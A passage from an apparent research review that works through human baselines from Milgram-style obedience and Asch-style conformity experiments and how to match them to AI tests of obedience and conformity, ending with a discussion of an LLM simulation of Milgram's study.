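In a second study, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017), Grzyb and Doliński told half of their 40 participants that they would later swap places with the learner. The researchers expected fear of revenge to reduce obedience. But 18 of the 20 people who expected to swap pressed all ten switches, as did 17 of the other 20. The experimenter rarely needed the prods, and had to say "Please continue" only four times to people who then finished. So most participants showed little of the open struggle that Milgram described.

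In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (October 2025), Grzyb and Doliński returned to the procedure and argued that Milgram's "teacher" was really an examiner, because he tested the learner without having taught him anything. Someone who had taught the learner might feel partly responsible for his mistakes and be less willing to punish him.

The study assigned 40 people to each role. In the examiner version, the learner studied eight pairs of syllables alone for eight minutes. In the teacher version, the participant spent those eight minutes teaching him, and he gradually improved. The shock session was the same for both groups. Thirty-six examiners (90%) and 31 teachers (77.5%) pressed the tenth switch.

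The difference was not statistically significant. Grzyb and Doliński still argue that it is probably real, partly because the teachers needed significantly more prods. In their own Bayesian analysis, however, the data from the yes-or-no measure fit "no difference" about seven times better than "some difference". The prods are therefore the better evidence that teaching made people more reluctant. The teachers had also spent more time with the learner, so teaching itself may not have been the cause. An AI test that has the model help the learner before punishing him should use the 77.5% figure rather than the 90%, because it comes from the closer match.

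*Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025), the latest study in the series to attract news coverage, examined the effect of the experimenter's sex by testing 80 people, half with a male professor and half with a female one. Petrova (2026) explains in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that the session again ended at the tenth switch. 88% of participants obeyed the woman and 90% obeyed the man, a difference of one person between groups of 40.

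The table sets these rates beside Burger's. The intervals come from the same formula as those for Milgram's conditions.

| Version | What counted as obedience | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger, main version | Going on after the demand at 150 volts | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% |
| Burger, a peer refuses first | Going on after the demand at 150 volts | 19 of 30 (63%) | 46–78% |
| Poland, male or female learner | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 72 of 80 (90%) | 81–95% |
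| Poland, with or without a later swap of roles | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 74–95% |
| Poland, examiner | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77–96% |
| Poland, participant teaches first | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 62–88% |
| Poland, female experimenter | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 35 of 40 (88%) | 74–95% |
| Poland, male experimenter | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77–96% |

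Such high rates make it hard to detect what increases obedience. If 90% of people already obey, a stronger authority can raise the rate by at most ten percentage points. A change that lowers obedience could have a larger effect, but perhaps only on people who hear stronger protests than those in the Polish sessions.

In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) recruited people online, replaced the large machine with a small device connected to a computer, and varied the location and stated purpose of the study. Participants obeyed about as often outside a university as inside one, and about as often for marketing as for science. This counts against engaged followership, but the session was again the short one, and a scientific purpose might matter more when the learner is demanding to leave.

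### Why 90% is not higher than 65%

Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* states that the 2017 Polish study produced more obedience than Milgram's original, while noting that its shocks were weaker. The comparison is misleading because the Polish participants had to press only ten switches, up to 150 volts, while Milgram's had to press 30, up to 450 volts, and so had 20 more chances to refuse. Everyone who reaches 450 volts has passed 150, so the obedience rate at 150 volts can never be lower than the rate at 450 in the same group.

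A fairer comparison uses the same point on the scale. The Polish team based its procedure on Milgram's condition 2, in which the learner does not complain about his heart. Jacobs compares the Polish 90% with 85% at 150 volts in that condition, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every man in condition 1 went past 150 volts, so the Polish participants would look less obedient by comparison.

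Even the 85% may not measure quite the same thing as the Polish figures. In Burger's analysis of condition 5, the 33 men counted as continuing at 150 volts had pressed the tenth switch, heard the learner's demand and then gone on. The Polish studies ended the session with that switch, so they counted people who pressed it as obedient even if they then refused to go on. If the 85% for condition 2 follows Burger's way of counting, more than 85% of Milgram's men in that condition pressed the switch.

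The Polish participants also did not have to ignore a demand for release. Grzyb and Doliński removed that demand from the 2025 teacher study to reduce stress, leaving only grunts and cries of pain. In their study of revenge, all five people who refused did so before the tenth switch. These sessions ended just before participants would have had to decide whether to continue after the learner demanded release, the decision that most separated obedient from disobedient participants in Packer's analysis.

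The Polish rates should not be projected to 450 volts as Burger's can be. In condition 2, 74% of the participants who carried on after hearing the learner demand to leave went on to finish. The Polish participants had not faced that choice, and some of the 90% would probably have stopped there. Multiplying 90% by 74% gives 66%, but for this reason the result does not confirm Milgram's 65%.

The right modern baseline for an AI test depends on where the test ends. If the test measures whether the model continues after the learner first demands release, Burger's 70% is the closest match. If it ends with the 150-volt shock and the learner only cries out, the Polish rate of about 90% is closer. If it runs to 450 volts, the baseline should be the observed rate from the matching Milgram condition. If that is condition 5, the 55% should appear beside the observed rate, labeled as a projection. Recording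 the model's decision at every switch allows all three comparisons from the same runs.

Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero also asked 793 people online to imagine themselves in the experiment and say when they would refuse to continue, a format closer to an AI test than any of these laboratory sessions. The professor's sex again made no significant difference, but people who scored higher on a measure of sexism said they would go further, whether the professor was a man or a woman. These answers are only predictions, so they cannot update Milgram's rate, but they could serve as a baseline for a model asked the same question in the same words.

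## Reading Asch's results by answer and by person

The usual figures for Asch's experiment are shares of answers. Shares of participants are different because most participants yielded on some trials and stayed independent on others. Writers also tend to mix figures from two reports on different groups of students.

### The 1951 and 1956 figures

Asch reported in *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (1951) that 13 (26%) of the 50 students whose answers produced the 32% figure never went along with the majority.

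The 123 students in the 1956 report made 542 errors in 1,476 critical answers (36.7%). Asch reported 36.8%, probably because he divided a rounded average of 4.41 errors by 12. The control group made three errors in 444 answers (0.7%). Twenty-nine of the 123 students (24%) made no errors.

The gap between 32% and 36.7% could easily be due to chance. Asch's three colleges differed by more than that in 1956, from 33.4% at a small private college to 43.0% at a large city college, and he found no significant difference between them. He also mentioned that a preliminary summary of the work had already appeared, so some of the 50 students may be among the 123. This possible overlap makes it unsafe to add the two groups together or treat one as a replication of the other.

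A paper should take all its figures from the same report. Simply Psychology gives a conformity rate of 32%, from Asch's 1951 report, but also says that about 5% of participants yielded on every critical trial, which matches the 6 of 123 participants in his 1956 report.

### How the errors were spread across people

The table shows how many people in the 1956 report made each number of errors on the 12 critical trials.

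| Errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (123) | 29 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Control group (37) | 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People made an average of 4.4 errors out of 12, but only 13 people made four or five. The most common result was no errors. Three or fewer errors were made by 64 people (52%), while 35 (28%) made eight or more. Six people yielded every time, and almost five times as many never yielded.

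People also tended to continue as they had started. Asch showed the same six critical comparisons twice, which let him compare the two halves of each session. He divided people into those with up to two errors in a half and those with three or more, and 101 of the 123 fell into the same category both times. Of the 94 people who made an error, 54 had done so by the second critical trial, and only seven made their first error in the second half.

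Some people almost never yielded, others nearly always did, and the rest fell in between, so the average of 37% is not a typical person's chance of yielding on each trial.

### Four true sentences from the same data

The 1956 results support each sentence in the table, which counts every error on a critical trial as yielding.

| Sentence | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of answers yielded to the majority | 542 of 1,476 (37%) | How often does a wrong majority get a wrong answer? |
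| About two-thirds of answers were independent | 934 of 1,476 (63%) | How often do people answer correctly despite the majority? |
| About three-quarters of people yielded at least once | 94 of 123 (76%) | How many people give in at some point during 12 critical trials? |
| About a quarter of people never yielded | 29 of 123 (24%) | How many people resist every time? |

A researcher has to choose a cut-off to count the people who usually yield, and none of these sentences gives that count. Thirty-nine people (32%) made errors on more than half of the critical trials, and 46 (37%) did so on at least half.

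LibreTexts' *The Asch Experiment* tells students that over a third of subjects conformed. This happens to be true if conforming means yielding on at least half of the trials, but the page's key points don't give that definition. A reader would probably take the sentence to mean that the other two-thirds never yielded, when only a quarter of all subjects never did.

AI tests often use multiple-choice questions and count only the answers that match the majority's. A comparison with these tests has to exclude 50 of Asch's 542 errors, in which people chose the wrong line that the actors had not chosen. In 49 of the 50 cases, that line was between the correct one and the majority's in length, so Asch interpreted these errors as compromises. The other 492 errors matched the majority's answer and made up exactly a third of all 1,476 answers. While 24% of people made no errors, about 28% never gave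 the majority's answer, because five people made no errors except compromises.

The baseline should therefore be 33.3% if the AI test counts only answers that match the majority's, and 36.7% if it counts every wrong answer.

### Converting between answers and people

Anyone who knows how many errors each person made can work out the share of answers. Here k is a number of errors and nₖ is the number of people who made that many:

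- share of answers = sum of (k × nₖ) ÷ (12 × number of people)
- for the 1956 group: (1 × 8 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 17 + … + 12 × 6) ÷ (12 × 123) = 542 ÷ 1,476 = 36.7%

The calculation does not work in reverse, because the 542 errors could have come from as few as 46 people (37%) or from all 123. If a paper reports only the share of wrong answers, its readers cannot tell how many people, or how many runs of a model, yielded at least once.

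So a model can match people on one measure and differ greatly on the other. A model with a 36.7% chance of yielding on every critical trial, regardless of its earlier answers, would give the same share of yielding answers as Asch's participants. But its chance of getting through 12 critical trials without yielding would be 0.633^12, or 0.4%. It would yield at least once in 99.6% of sessions, whereas 76% of people yielded at least once.

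The share of people who yield at least once also depends on how many chances they get. In Asch's experiment, it was 17% after one critical trial, 44% after two, 64% after four, 71% after six and 76% after all 12. The human baseline for an AI test with four critical questions per conversation should therefore be 64%, assuming the questions are as tempting as Asch's first four.

Some tests ask only one question in each conversation, so the model encounters a wrong group answer at most once. The closest human result is the first critical trial, on which 21 of the 123 participants (17%) made an error. When Asch repeated the same lines with the same wrong answer halfway through the session, 43 participants (35%) made an error. He suggested that the first disagreement had caught people unprepared and that they might have dismissed it as a passing mistake. By the second critical trial, 36% of answers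 were already wrong, so the low rate applies only to a person's first encounter with a wrong majority.

The human figure is also less precise than it looks, because errors cluster in particular people. Treating the 1,476 answers as separate observations gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But 12 answers from one person contain much less information than single answers from 12 people. Using each person's total instead gives a margin of almost 6 points and a 95% interval from 31% to 42%.

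### Allies and the size of the majority

The figures so far come from experiments in which each participant faced a unanimous group alone. Asch also varied the number of actors and gave some participants an ally.

Smaller groups had much less influence. According to tutor2u's *Conformity*, a study guide, participants yielded on 3% of critical trials when they faced one actor and on 12.8% when they faced two. With three or more actors the rate levelled off at around a third, and Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) puts it near 30% for larger majorities. The human baseline for an AI test where a single user or agent contradicts the model is therefore about 3%. A model that gives in on 20% of questions in such a test would yield far more often than people did in the equivalent condition, even though it would look fairly independent compared with the usual 32%.

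Participants yielded less when they had an ally, even if everyone else in the group still opposed them. In the 1951 report, the error rate fell from the usual 32% to 5.5%, about a sixth, when one of the actors answered correctly throughout. This was lower than the rate when participants faced only two actors, who both gave the wrong answer. In his 1955 article, Asch described a smaller drop, to about a quarter of the usual level. By either figure, the group's unanimity mattered more than its size once the group had a few members.

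Asch then took the ally away in different ways:

- **The ally changed sides.** After several correct answers, he began to agree with the majority. Yielding went back up to about a third.
- **The ally left.** He told the group that he had an appointment with the dean. Participants made more errors after he had gone, but fewer than when an ally had changed sides.
- **The allies gave way gradually.** All the actors started with correct answers and then went over to the wrong ones, until by the sixth trial they were unanimous. Participants stayed independent as long as one other person agreed with them, and yielded more once they had nobody left.

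In a test where several AI agents discuss a question, one agent may support the model in the opening round and then agree with the others. The appropriate baseline is then about a third, the rate Asch found after the ally changed sides. The 5.5% figure applies only if the agent supports the model on every question.

### What Asch thought he had found

Asch wanted to know whether a group would still have influence when it was plainly wrong, not to show that people are conformists. Harford (2015) explains in *The truth about our norm core* that earlier studies had already found conformity on questions with no clear answer, such as which of two ungrammatical sentences was worse.

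In the 1956 report, Asch criticised psychologists who treated submission to the group as the model for all social influence. He argued that people's efforts to stay independent are as real as their conformity, and that a theory has to explain both. He called the majority's effect considerable, but "by no means complete, or even the strongest force at work". He thought the strongest force was the evidence of the lines themselves, since most answers were correct in all three colleges.

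He supported this with the shape of the distribution. Floyd Allport had earlier found what he called J curves of conformity, in which most people's behaviour clusters at the point set by a rule or a group. Asch's results also peaked at one end, but at zero errors, the point farthest from the majority's position.

Asch's claim that the evidence of the lines was the strongest force depends partly on the lines he used. Participants made errors on 28% of critical trials when the line they had to match was 3 inches long, on 35% when it was 5 inches and on 48% when it was 8 inches. On the fourth critical trial, which used an 8-inch line, 67 of the 123 participants (54%) gave a wrong answer. If Asch had used only 8-inch lines, about half of all answers would have been wrong, and his case for the claim would have been weaker. The control group made almost no errors at any length, so the longer lines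 were not simply too hard to judge.

The "two-thirds independent" figure is therefore an average over one set of questions. On an AI test with different questions, people might answer independently more or less often, even if the majority behaved exactly like Asch's.

### How the study became known for conformity

The emphasis on conformity started early. In 1955, Scientific American introduced Asch's article about the work with the question "how strong is the urge toward social conformity?"

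In a 1990 paper, Ronald Friend, Yvonne Rafferty and Dana Bramel examined how textbooks from the 1950s to the 1980s presented Asch's experiment. They found that the books typically stressed conformity and neglected independence. Harford reports that Friend later updated the work and found that newer textbooks stressed conformity more than ever.

Richard Griggs reached the same conclusion in 2015 after checking 20 recent introductory psychology textbooks. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, gives his counts:

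| What the textbook included | Books out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The share of answers that went along with the majority | 14 |
| The share of answers that went against it | 1 |
| The share of people who yielded at least once | 16 |
| The share of people who were independent at least once | 0 |
| Any study that criticised the conformity interpretation | 3 |
| Asch's interviews with participants | 1 |

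Griggs found a similar pattern in social psychology textbooks, and called the situation "truly baffling".

Some of these omissions do more harm than others. A student who reads that 37% of answers were wrong and that 76% of participants yielded at least once can work out that 63% of answers were right and that 24% of participants never yielded. But the student can't work out from these numbers that 95% of participants gave at least one independent answer, or that half made three errors or fewer. A student who knows only that three-quarters of people conformed could easily imagine that they did so on most trials.

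The 76% and the 95% also come from applying the same strict rule in opposite directions. Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* discusses a "zero-tolerance norm", under which a single yielded answer makes someone a conformer. The usual defence of this norm is that the right answer was obvious, so anyone who gave a different one was denying the truth. If a single independent answer made someone independent, nearly everyone would qualify. Under these two rules, 88 of the 123 participants would count as both conformers and independents.

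### Why the smaller share may matter more

The best argument for emphasising conformity starts from the control group. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, compare the 76% of people who yielded at least once with an error rate of under 1% for people judging alone. The task is so easy that almost everyone gets it right alone, so correct answers need no explanation and the errors show the group's effect.

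The comparison between Asch's control group and the people under group pressure is fairer if it uses the same measure for both. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% in the control group to 36.7% under group pressure, and the share of people who made at least one error rose from 5% (2 of 37) to 76%. Both are very large effects for a procedure with so little open pressure. The finding that 95% of people under pressure were independent at least once looks less impressive because the figure for the control group was 100%.

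Themantic Education reports that some participants still agreed with the majority's wrong answer when the lines differed by 7 inches, although Asch had expected conformity to disappear once the error was large enough.

The two camps disagree less about the data than about which question to ask. Critics of the conformity reading are right that most people gave correct answers most of the time, and a textbook that leaves this out misleads its readers. But to measure how a unanimous group changes people's answers, a psychologist has to subtract the errors they would have made without the group, which leaves a rise of 36 percentage points in the error rate.

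The same subtraction is necessary for a model. A model that gets 15% of questions wrong alone and 40% wrong when facing a wrong majority has a higher error rate than Asch's participants, but the majority raised its error rate by only 25 points, compared with 36 for people. A researcher can avoid this problem by first asking the model every question several times without a group, and then using only the questions it reliably gets right.

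## Explaining and updating the conformity figure

A wrong majority raised the error rate in Asch's experiment by 36 percentage points. People could have given those extra wrong answers because they wanted to fit in, or because they thought the group might be right. An AI test may reproduce only the second pressure. A model that reads a list of other agents' answers gets the same evidence as Asch's participants did, but it doesn't face possible ridicule from people in the same room.

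### What participants told Asch

Asch interviewed participants after their sessions. In his 1951 report, he sorted those who had yielded into three categories:

- **Distorted perception:** A very few people said they had come to see the majority's line as the right one.
- **Distorted judgment:** Most of those who yielded saw that another line matched better, but decided that their own eyes must be wrong.
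- **Distorted action:** Others knew that the majority was wrong and gave its answer anyway, because they could not bear to seem different or inferior.

It is unclear how common each category was. The 1951 report classifies most people who yielded under distorted judgment, but The Psychologist says many participants told Asch they had gone along out of awkwardness and had been certain all along that the group was wrong. Either account could be self-serving, because doubting your eyes sounds less weak than being afraid to stand out, and claiming you knew all along defends your eyesight. Asch's 1955 article also reports that people who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. The interviews are good evidence that both motives existed, but not of how many wrong answers each produced.

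### Fitting in and using others' answers as evidence

Deutsch and Gerard named the two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), and psychologists still use their terms. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another," as when someone hides what he sees to avoid ridicule. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality," as when someone decides that several people's eyesight is more reliable than his own.

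Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students at New York University. In the face-to-face version, three actors called out their answers before the participant, much as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous version, four real participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that the lights on a panel showed the other three people's answers, but an accomplice controlled the lights.

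In another anonymous version, the experimenter told participants that 20 groups were competing and that the five with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. In other versions, participants wrote down their answers before they learned anyone else's.

Everyone judged two series of lines, each with 12 critical trials. In one series the lines stayed in view, and in the other the experimenter removed them before anyone answered. The table converts the average number of errors into yielding rates, counting only errors that matched the majority's. Each version had 11 to 15 participants.

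| Version | Lines in view | Lines removed |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 25% | 34% |
| Anonymous | 23% | 26% |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 47% | 57% |
| Face to face, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 8% | 6% |
| Face to face, own answer first on a signed sheet | 9% | 12% |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 14% | 19% |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 5% | 6% |
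| Anonymous, own answer first on a signed sheet | 8% | 4% |

People who answered anonymously still yielded on 23% of trials with the lines in view, although Asch's control group made errors on only 0.7%. Deutsch and Gerard took this as a sign of informational influence. But their questionnaires showed that many participants had not realised their answers were anonymous, so some normative influence probably remained.

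The experiment is also too small to show how much anonymity matters. Across both series, yielding was about five percentage points lower in the anonymous version than face to face. Deutsch and Gerard reported this gap as highly significant. But if their participants varied as much as Asch's did, the margin of error on the gap would be about 24 points with 13 people per group.

Asch's participants conformed much less when they wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, he concluded that normative influence had caused more of the conformity than informational influence.

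The prize had a clearer effect, roughly doubling the anonymous rate. Seven of the 15 people who could win tickets mentioned feeling obligated to their group, while nobody in the version without a prize did. A shared goal can therefore increase yielding even when the goal is accuracy.

People yielded much less when they wrote down their own answer first. An AI test resembles these versions if the model answers alone and then sees the group's answers in the same conversation, because its first answer stays on record. For such a test with clear questions, the closest human baseline is 8% or 9%, rather than a third.

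The order of the questions also mattered. Participants who started with the removed lines averaged 5.7 errors across both series, compared with 4.1 for those who started with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people who had given in once, when they were less sure, found it easier to give in again. An AI test that keeps all its questions in one conversation should therefore vary their order.

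### Occasional yielding as a compromise

In 2006, Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer argued that occasionally yielding was a reasonable response to a difficult situation. According to Cognition and Culture's summary, they held that participants cared about telling the truth, taking other people's claims seriously, and respecting both their own views and everyone else's. A participant who dissented on most trials and agreed on a few could report what he saw while showing the others that he had not dismissed them. Hodges had already outlined this "nonconformist account" of the experiment in *Asch and the balance of values* (2004).

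The argument fits the behaviour of most participants, since 88 of Asch's 123 yielded to the group on some trials and answered independently on others. Fear of ridicule explains this pattern less well, because a person who has already contradicted the group five times has little to gain by agreeing the sixth time.

Trusting the group was also more reasonable than it looks. Suppose that everyone judges the lines independently and makes an error 0.7% of the time, like Asch's control group. If one person disagrees with three others, there are two possibilities:

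- The one person is wrong and the other three are right: 0.007 × 0.993³ ≈ 0.0069
- The one person is right and the other three are wrong: 0.993 × 0.007³ ≈ 0.0000003

The first possibility is about 20,000 times more likely. A participant who believed that the others were sincere and had judged independently therefore had a strong reason to doubt himself. He also had reasons not to, because he could look at the lines again, and the others might have copied whoever spoke first, as some of Asch's participants suspected.

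The private-answer results support Hodges and Geyer's point about trust in the others' eyesight better than their point about respect for the group. People can't show respect for a group through answers that the group can't trace to them. If people yielded mainly to be considerate, yielding should have almost disappeared in the anonymous version, but it stayed at 23%. Trust could explain this, but it could also be that participants didn't realise they were anonymous.

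The group prize is a harder test for Hodges and Geyer's account. An honest answer would have helped everyone win, so truth and concern for others should both have favoured independence, yet people yielded twice as often. Hodges and Geyer could reply that a person who doubts his own eyes helps the team by following the majority. But their account could then explain either more yielding or less, which would make it hard to disprove.

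### A British replication with almost no yielding

If yielding depends on people's values, it might change as those values change. Perrin and Spencer reported in 1980 that they had repeated Asch's experiment with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry. According to the University of Derby, a participant joined the wrong majority on only one of 396 trials.

At 12 critical trials per person, that is 33 people, one of whom yielded once. The 95% interval for the share of people who yield at least once runs from about 1% to 15%. In Asch's experiment 76% did, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

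Perrin and Spencer called Asch's result "a child of its time," arguing that universities had come to value individuality and questioning the status quo more. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, describe several replies. Doms and van Avermaet found substantial conformity among Belgian students and called the effect "timeless" in the title of their 1981 paper. Other researchers found levels comparable to Asch's in Britain, the Netherlands and Portugal. Nicholson, Cole and Rocklin found low but measurable conformity among British students in 1985, and suggested that the Falklands War had made Britain more cohesive.

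These explanations are guesses, since none of the researchers measured the change in values that supposedly caused the difference in conformity. Perrin and Spencer's choice of students is an equally plausible explanation, because people trained in measurement may be unusually confident in their own readings.

The best evidence against a simple change over time comes from Perrin and Spencer. They also tested young offenders, using probation officers as the majority. Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a set of study notes, reports that conformity was similar to that in Asch's experiments. The offenders lived in the same country at about the same time as the science students but had much more reason to worry about disagreeing with the group.

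The 0.3% yielding rate from the science students therefore does not update Asch's figure for people in general. It might suit a comparison with technically trained people, but it comes from one small sample.

### What 133 experiments found

Bond and Smith's meta-analysis combined the results of 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. All used Asch's line task with an adult facing a unanimous majority of at least two people. Some used actors in the same room, while others put participants in booths and showed them false answers.

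The average error rate was 29%, and individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used Asch's exact lines and live actors averaged 25%, below the 37% Asch found.

Bond and Smith then estimated how different features affected the size of the effect. They measured the effect as the difference in errors between people under group pressure and people judging alone, divided by the standard deviation of the group under pressure, which describes how much people in that group differed from one another. This standard deviation was about 32 percentage points in Asch's 1956 group, and that figure can be used to roughly convert their results back into yielding rates.

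**Change over time.** Conformity in the 97 US experiments fell by 0.008 standard deviations a year, or roughly ten percentage points over 40 years. The decline was statistically significant only after Bond and Smith accounted for other features of the experiments. For example, later experiments included more women, who yielded more than men, and this partly hid the decline. Larsen had suggested that conformity fell during the Vietnam era and then recovered, but the combined data showed no such pattern.

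The average conformity effect was 1.04 standard deviations in US experiments on women and 0.85 in those on men, a difference of about six percentage points.

**Line differences.** In the US experiments, people yielded more when the majority's line was closer to the correct length.

**Culture.** Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or group before their own, than in individualist ones. Bond and Smith found this using three surveys of national values. Two countries 50 points apart on Geert Hofstede's individualism scale, which runs from roughly 0 to 100, would differ in conformity by about 0.35 standard deviations, or 11 percentage points.

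The cultural estimate depends on few experiments outside the United States. Ten of the 17 countries contributed only one experiment each, and almost all the participants were students. Bond and Smith also warned that "conformity" may be the wrong word in cultures where agreeing in public while disagreeing in private is considered tactful.

Hiding the participant's answer from the majority made no significant difference to yielding overall, but only 14 of the 133 experiments hid it. When Bond and Smith looked only at experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines and excluded four unusual results, people yielded less in private. Privacy probably reduces yielding, but the evidence does not support a precise correction.

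### The Swiss replication

Newer experiments have not continued the downward trend. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus in spring 2021. Their average age was 22.6, and 61% were women. Each participant joined five actors and called out answers to ten line tasks, six of them critical trials.

Franzen and Mader excluded eight people, including three who recognised the experiment or suspected the actors. In the unpaid version, the remaining 99 participants gave wrong answers on 33% of critical trials. The 95% interval, estimated from the published test results, is about 28% to 38%. If the US decline had applied here and continued until 2021, the rate would more likely have been around 20%.

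The average again hides large differences between questions, with error rates from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another.

Franzen and Mader cite other recent results in the same range. Takano and Sogon found an error rate of 25% among 40 male students in Japan, and Ušto and colleagues found 35% among students in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai ran a version of Asch's experiment without actors. According to The Psychologist, they tested 104 people in groups of four and gave one person in each group different filter glasses, so that person saw a different line as the match. The other three could then sincerely contradict that person. The 16 women in this position conformed about as often as Asch's participants, while the ten men did not conform. Both samples are too small to support a separate baseline.

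**Paying for correct answers.** Franzen and Mader paid another 103 participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs everyone received. These participants had an error rate of 25%, eight percentage points lower than without the bonus. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the bonus probably reduced errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

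A reward for accuracy could reduce yielding among people who know the right answer and only want to fit in, since they would lose the reward by giving the group's wrong answer, but it could increase yielding among people who are unsure, since it gives them more reason to use the group's answer. In a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, a reward roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. An AI test that promises the model a reward for accuracy should therefore use a human baseline from a task of similar difficulty.

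**Political opinions.** The same participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the actors answer. For each question, Franzen and Mader had the actors answer "yes" in front of some participants and "no" in front of others.

| Who should have more power or freedom? | "Yes" after the group said yes | "Yes" after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
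| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average difference was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%. It is not an error rate, because these questions have no correct answer. It also does not mean that the group changed 38% of people's minds in one direction. Everyone heard a group before answering, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from groups that said yes and how much from groups that said no.

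An earlier experiment by Richard Crutchfield did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people who thought that others had agreed. A researcher testing whether an AI conforms on opinions should run the model with a group that agrees with the statement, with a group that disagrees, and with no group.

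### Who is in the majority

Most of these experiments used fellow students as the majority. In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) varied whether participants saw the majority as members of their own group or another group, a comparison that some AI studies have since adapted. The yielding rate was 58% with an own-group majority and 8% with an other-group majority, compared with a usual rate of 32%.

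Bond and Smith explain that the in-group consisted of psychology students from a neighbouring university, whom the participants did not know, and that the out-group studied a different subject. Psychology students have no better eyesight than other students, so informational influence alone does not easily explain the gap. Participants seem to have expected to agree with people like themselves, or to have cared more about what those people thought.

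*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists the Bosnian study as another case in which people conformed more to an in-group majority. But the gap is usually much smaller than 50 points. Bond and Smith estimated that an out-group majority reduced the effect in US experiments by 0.21 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points. The reduction was not significant in their analyses of all 17 countries once they accounted for cultural values. The 58% and 8% are therefore suitable baselines only for a test that makes group membership as prominent as Abrams and colleagues did.

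### A range for the human baseline

The evidence supports a human baseline between 25% and 37% for students who call out answers to easy questions after a unanimous group of at least three peers. The lower figure is the average of the close replications, and the upper is Asch's 1956 result. The Swiss 33% is the best single figure for a recent sample. A typical replication found less yielding than Asch did, so reporting only 37% would make many models look more independent than people.

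Tests with certain features need a figure at one end of this range or outside it. The table compares yielding rates with and without each feature in the same study, except in the last two rows, where the 32% is the usual rate.

| Feature | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants record their own answer first | 25% | 8–9% | Deutsch and Gerard |
| The majority cannot identify the answer | 25% | 23% | Deutsch and Gerard |
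| An anonymous group competes for a prize | 23% | 47% | Deutsch and Gerard |
| Each correct answer earns money | 33% | 25% | Franzen and Mader |
| The majority is explicitly an in-group | 32% | 58% | Abrams and colleagues |
| The majority is explicitly an out-group | 32% | 8% | Abrams and colleagues |

A researcher should not add these differences together. Subtracting 16 points from 33% because participants recorded their own answers, and another 24 because the majority was an out-group, would give a yielding rate of minus 7%. A test that combines several of these features needs a human comparison group tested under the same conditions.

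## How published AI studies have used the human figures

Three obedience studies compare their results with Milgram's 65%, but only one closely followed the condition that produced that figure. Of three conformity studies, one misstates Asch's result, one uses his figure of 32%, and one compares each model only with itself.

### A model that writes about the participant

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) examines how well a model can predict what people do in an experiment. Its Milgram simulation used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

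The model continued a written record about the teacher instead of playing the role itself. A program supplied the start of the record, in which a named person, such as Ms. Wagner, was taking part in a study of memory and learning, and the model wrote what she did next. The program then prompted the model to choose whether the experimenter would note that she did or did not shock the learner, and added the scripted reaction that fitted the choice. This repeated through 30 shock levels or until she stopped. In one sample, she ends the session at 315 volts by pushing a red stop button.

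Aher and colleagues created 100 simulated participants by changing the title and surname, and 75 of them went to 450 volts. They compared this with Milgram's condition 1, in which 26 of 40 men (65%) did so. This was the right condition to use, because in both studies the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering. The difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points. The simulated refusals peaked at 300 volts, as they did in Milgram's experiment, where five of the 14 men who disobeyed stopped there.

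This is evidence only about prediction. A model can write a convincing story about someone who obeys and still refuse to harm anyone itself, so the 75% figure doesn't show whether the model would be safe in a job.

The match may not carry over to later models either. In another simulation, Aher and colleagues had text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer general-knowledge questions as simulated people would. At least half of the simulated people gave exactly the right figure, even for obscure ones such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be truthful had made them worse at imitating people who don't know the answer. Training models to avoid harm could similarly make them underestimate how often people obey.

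### Obedience on a 12-button machine

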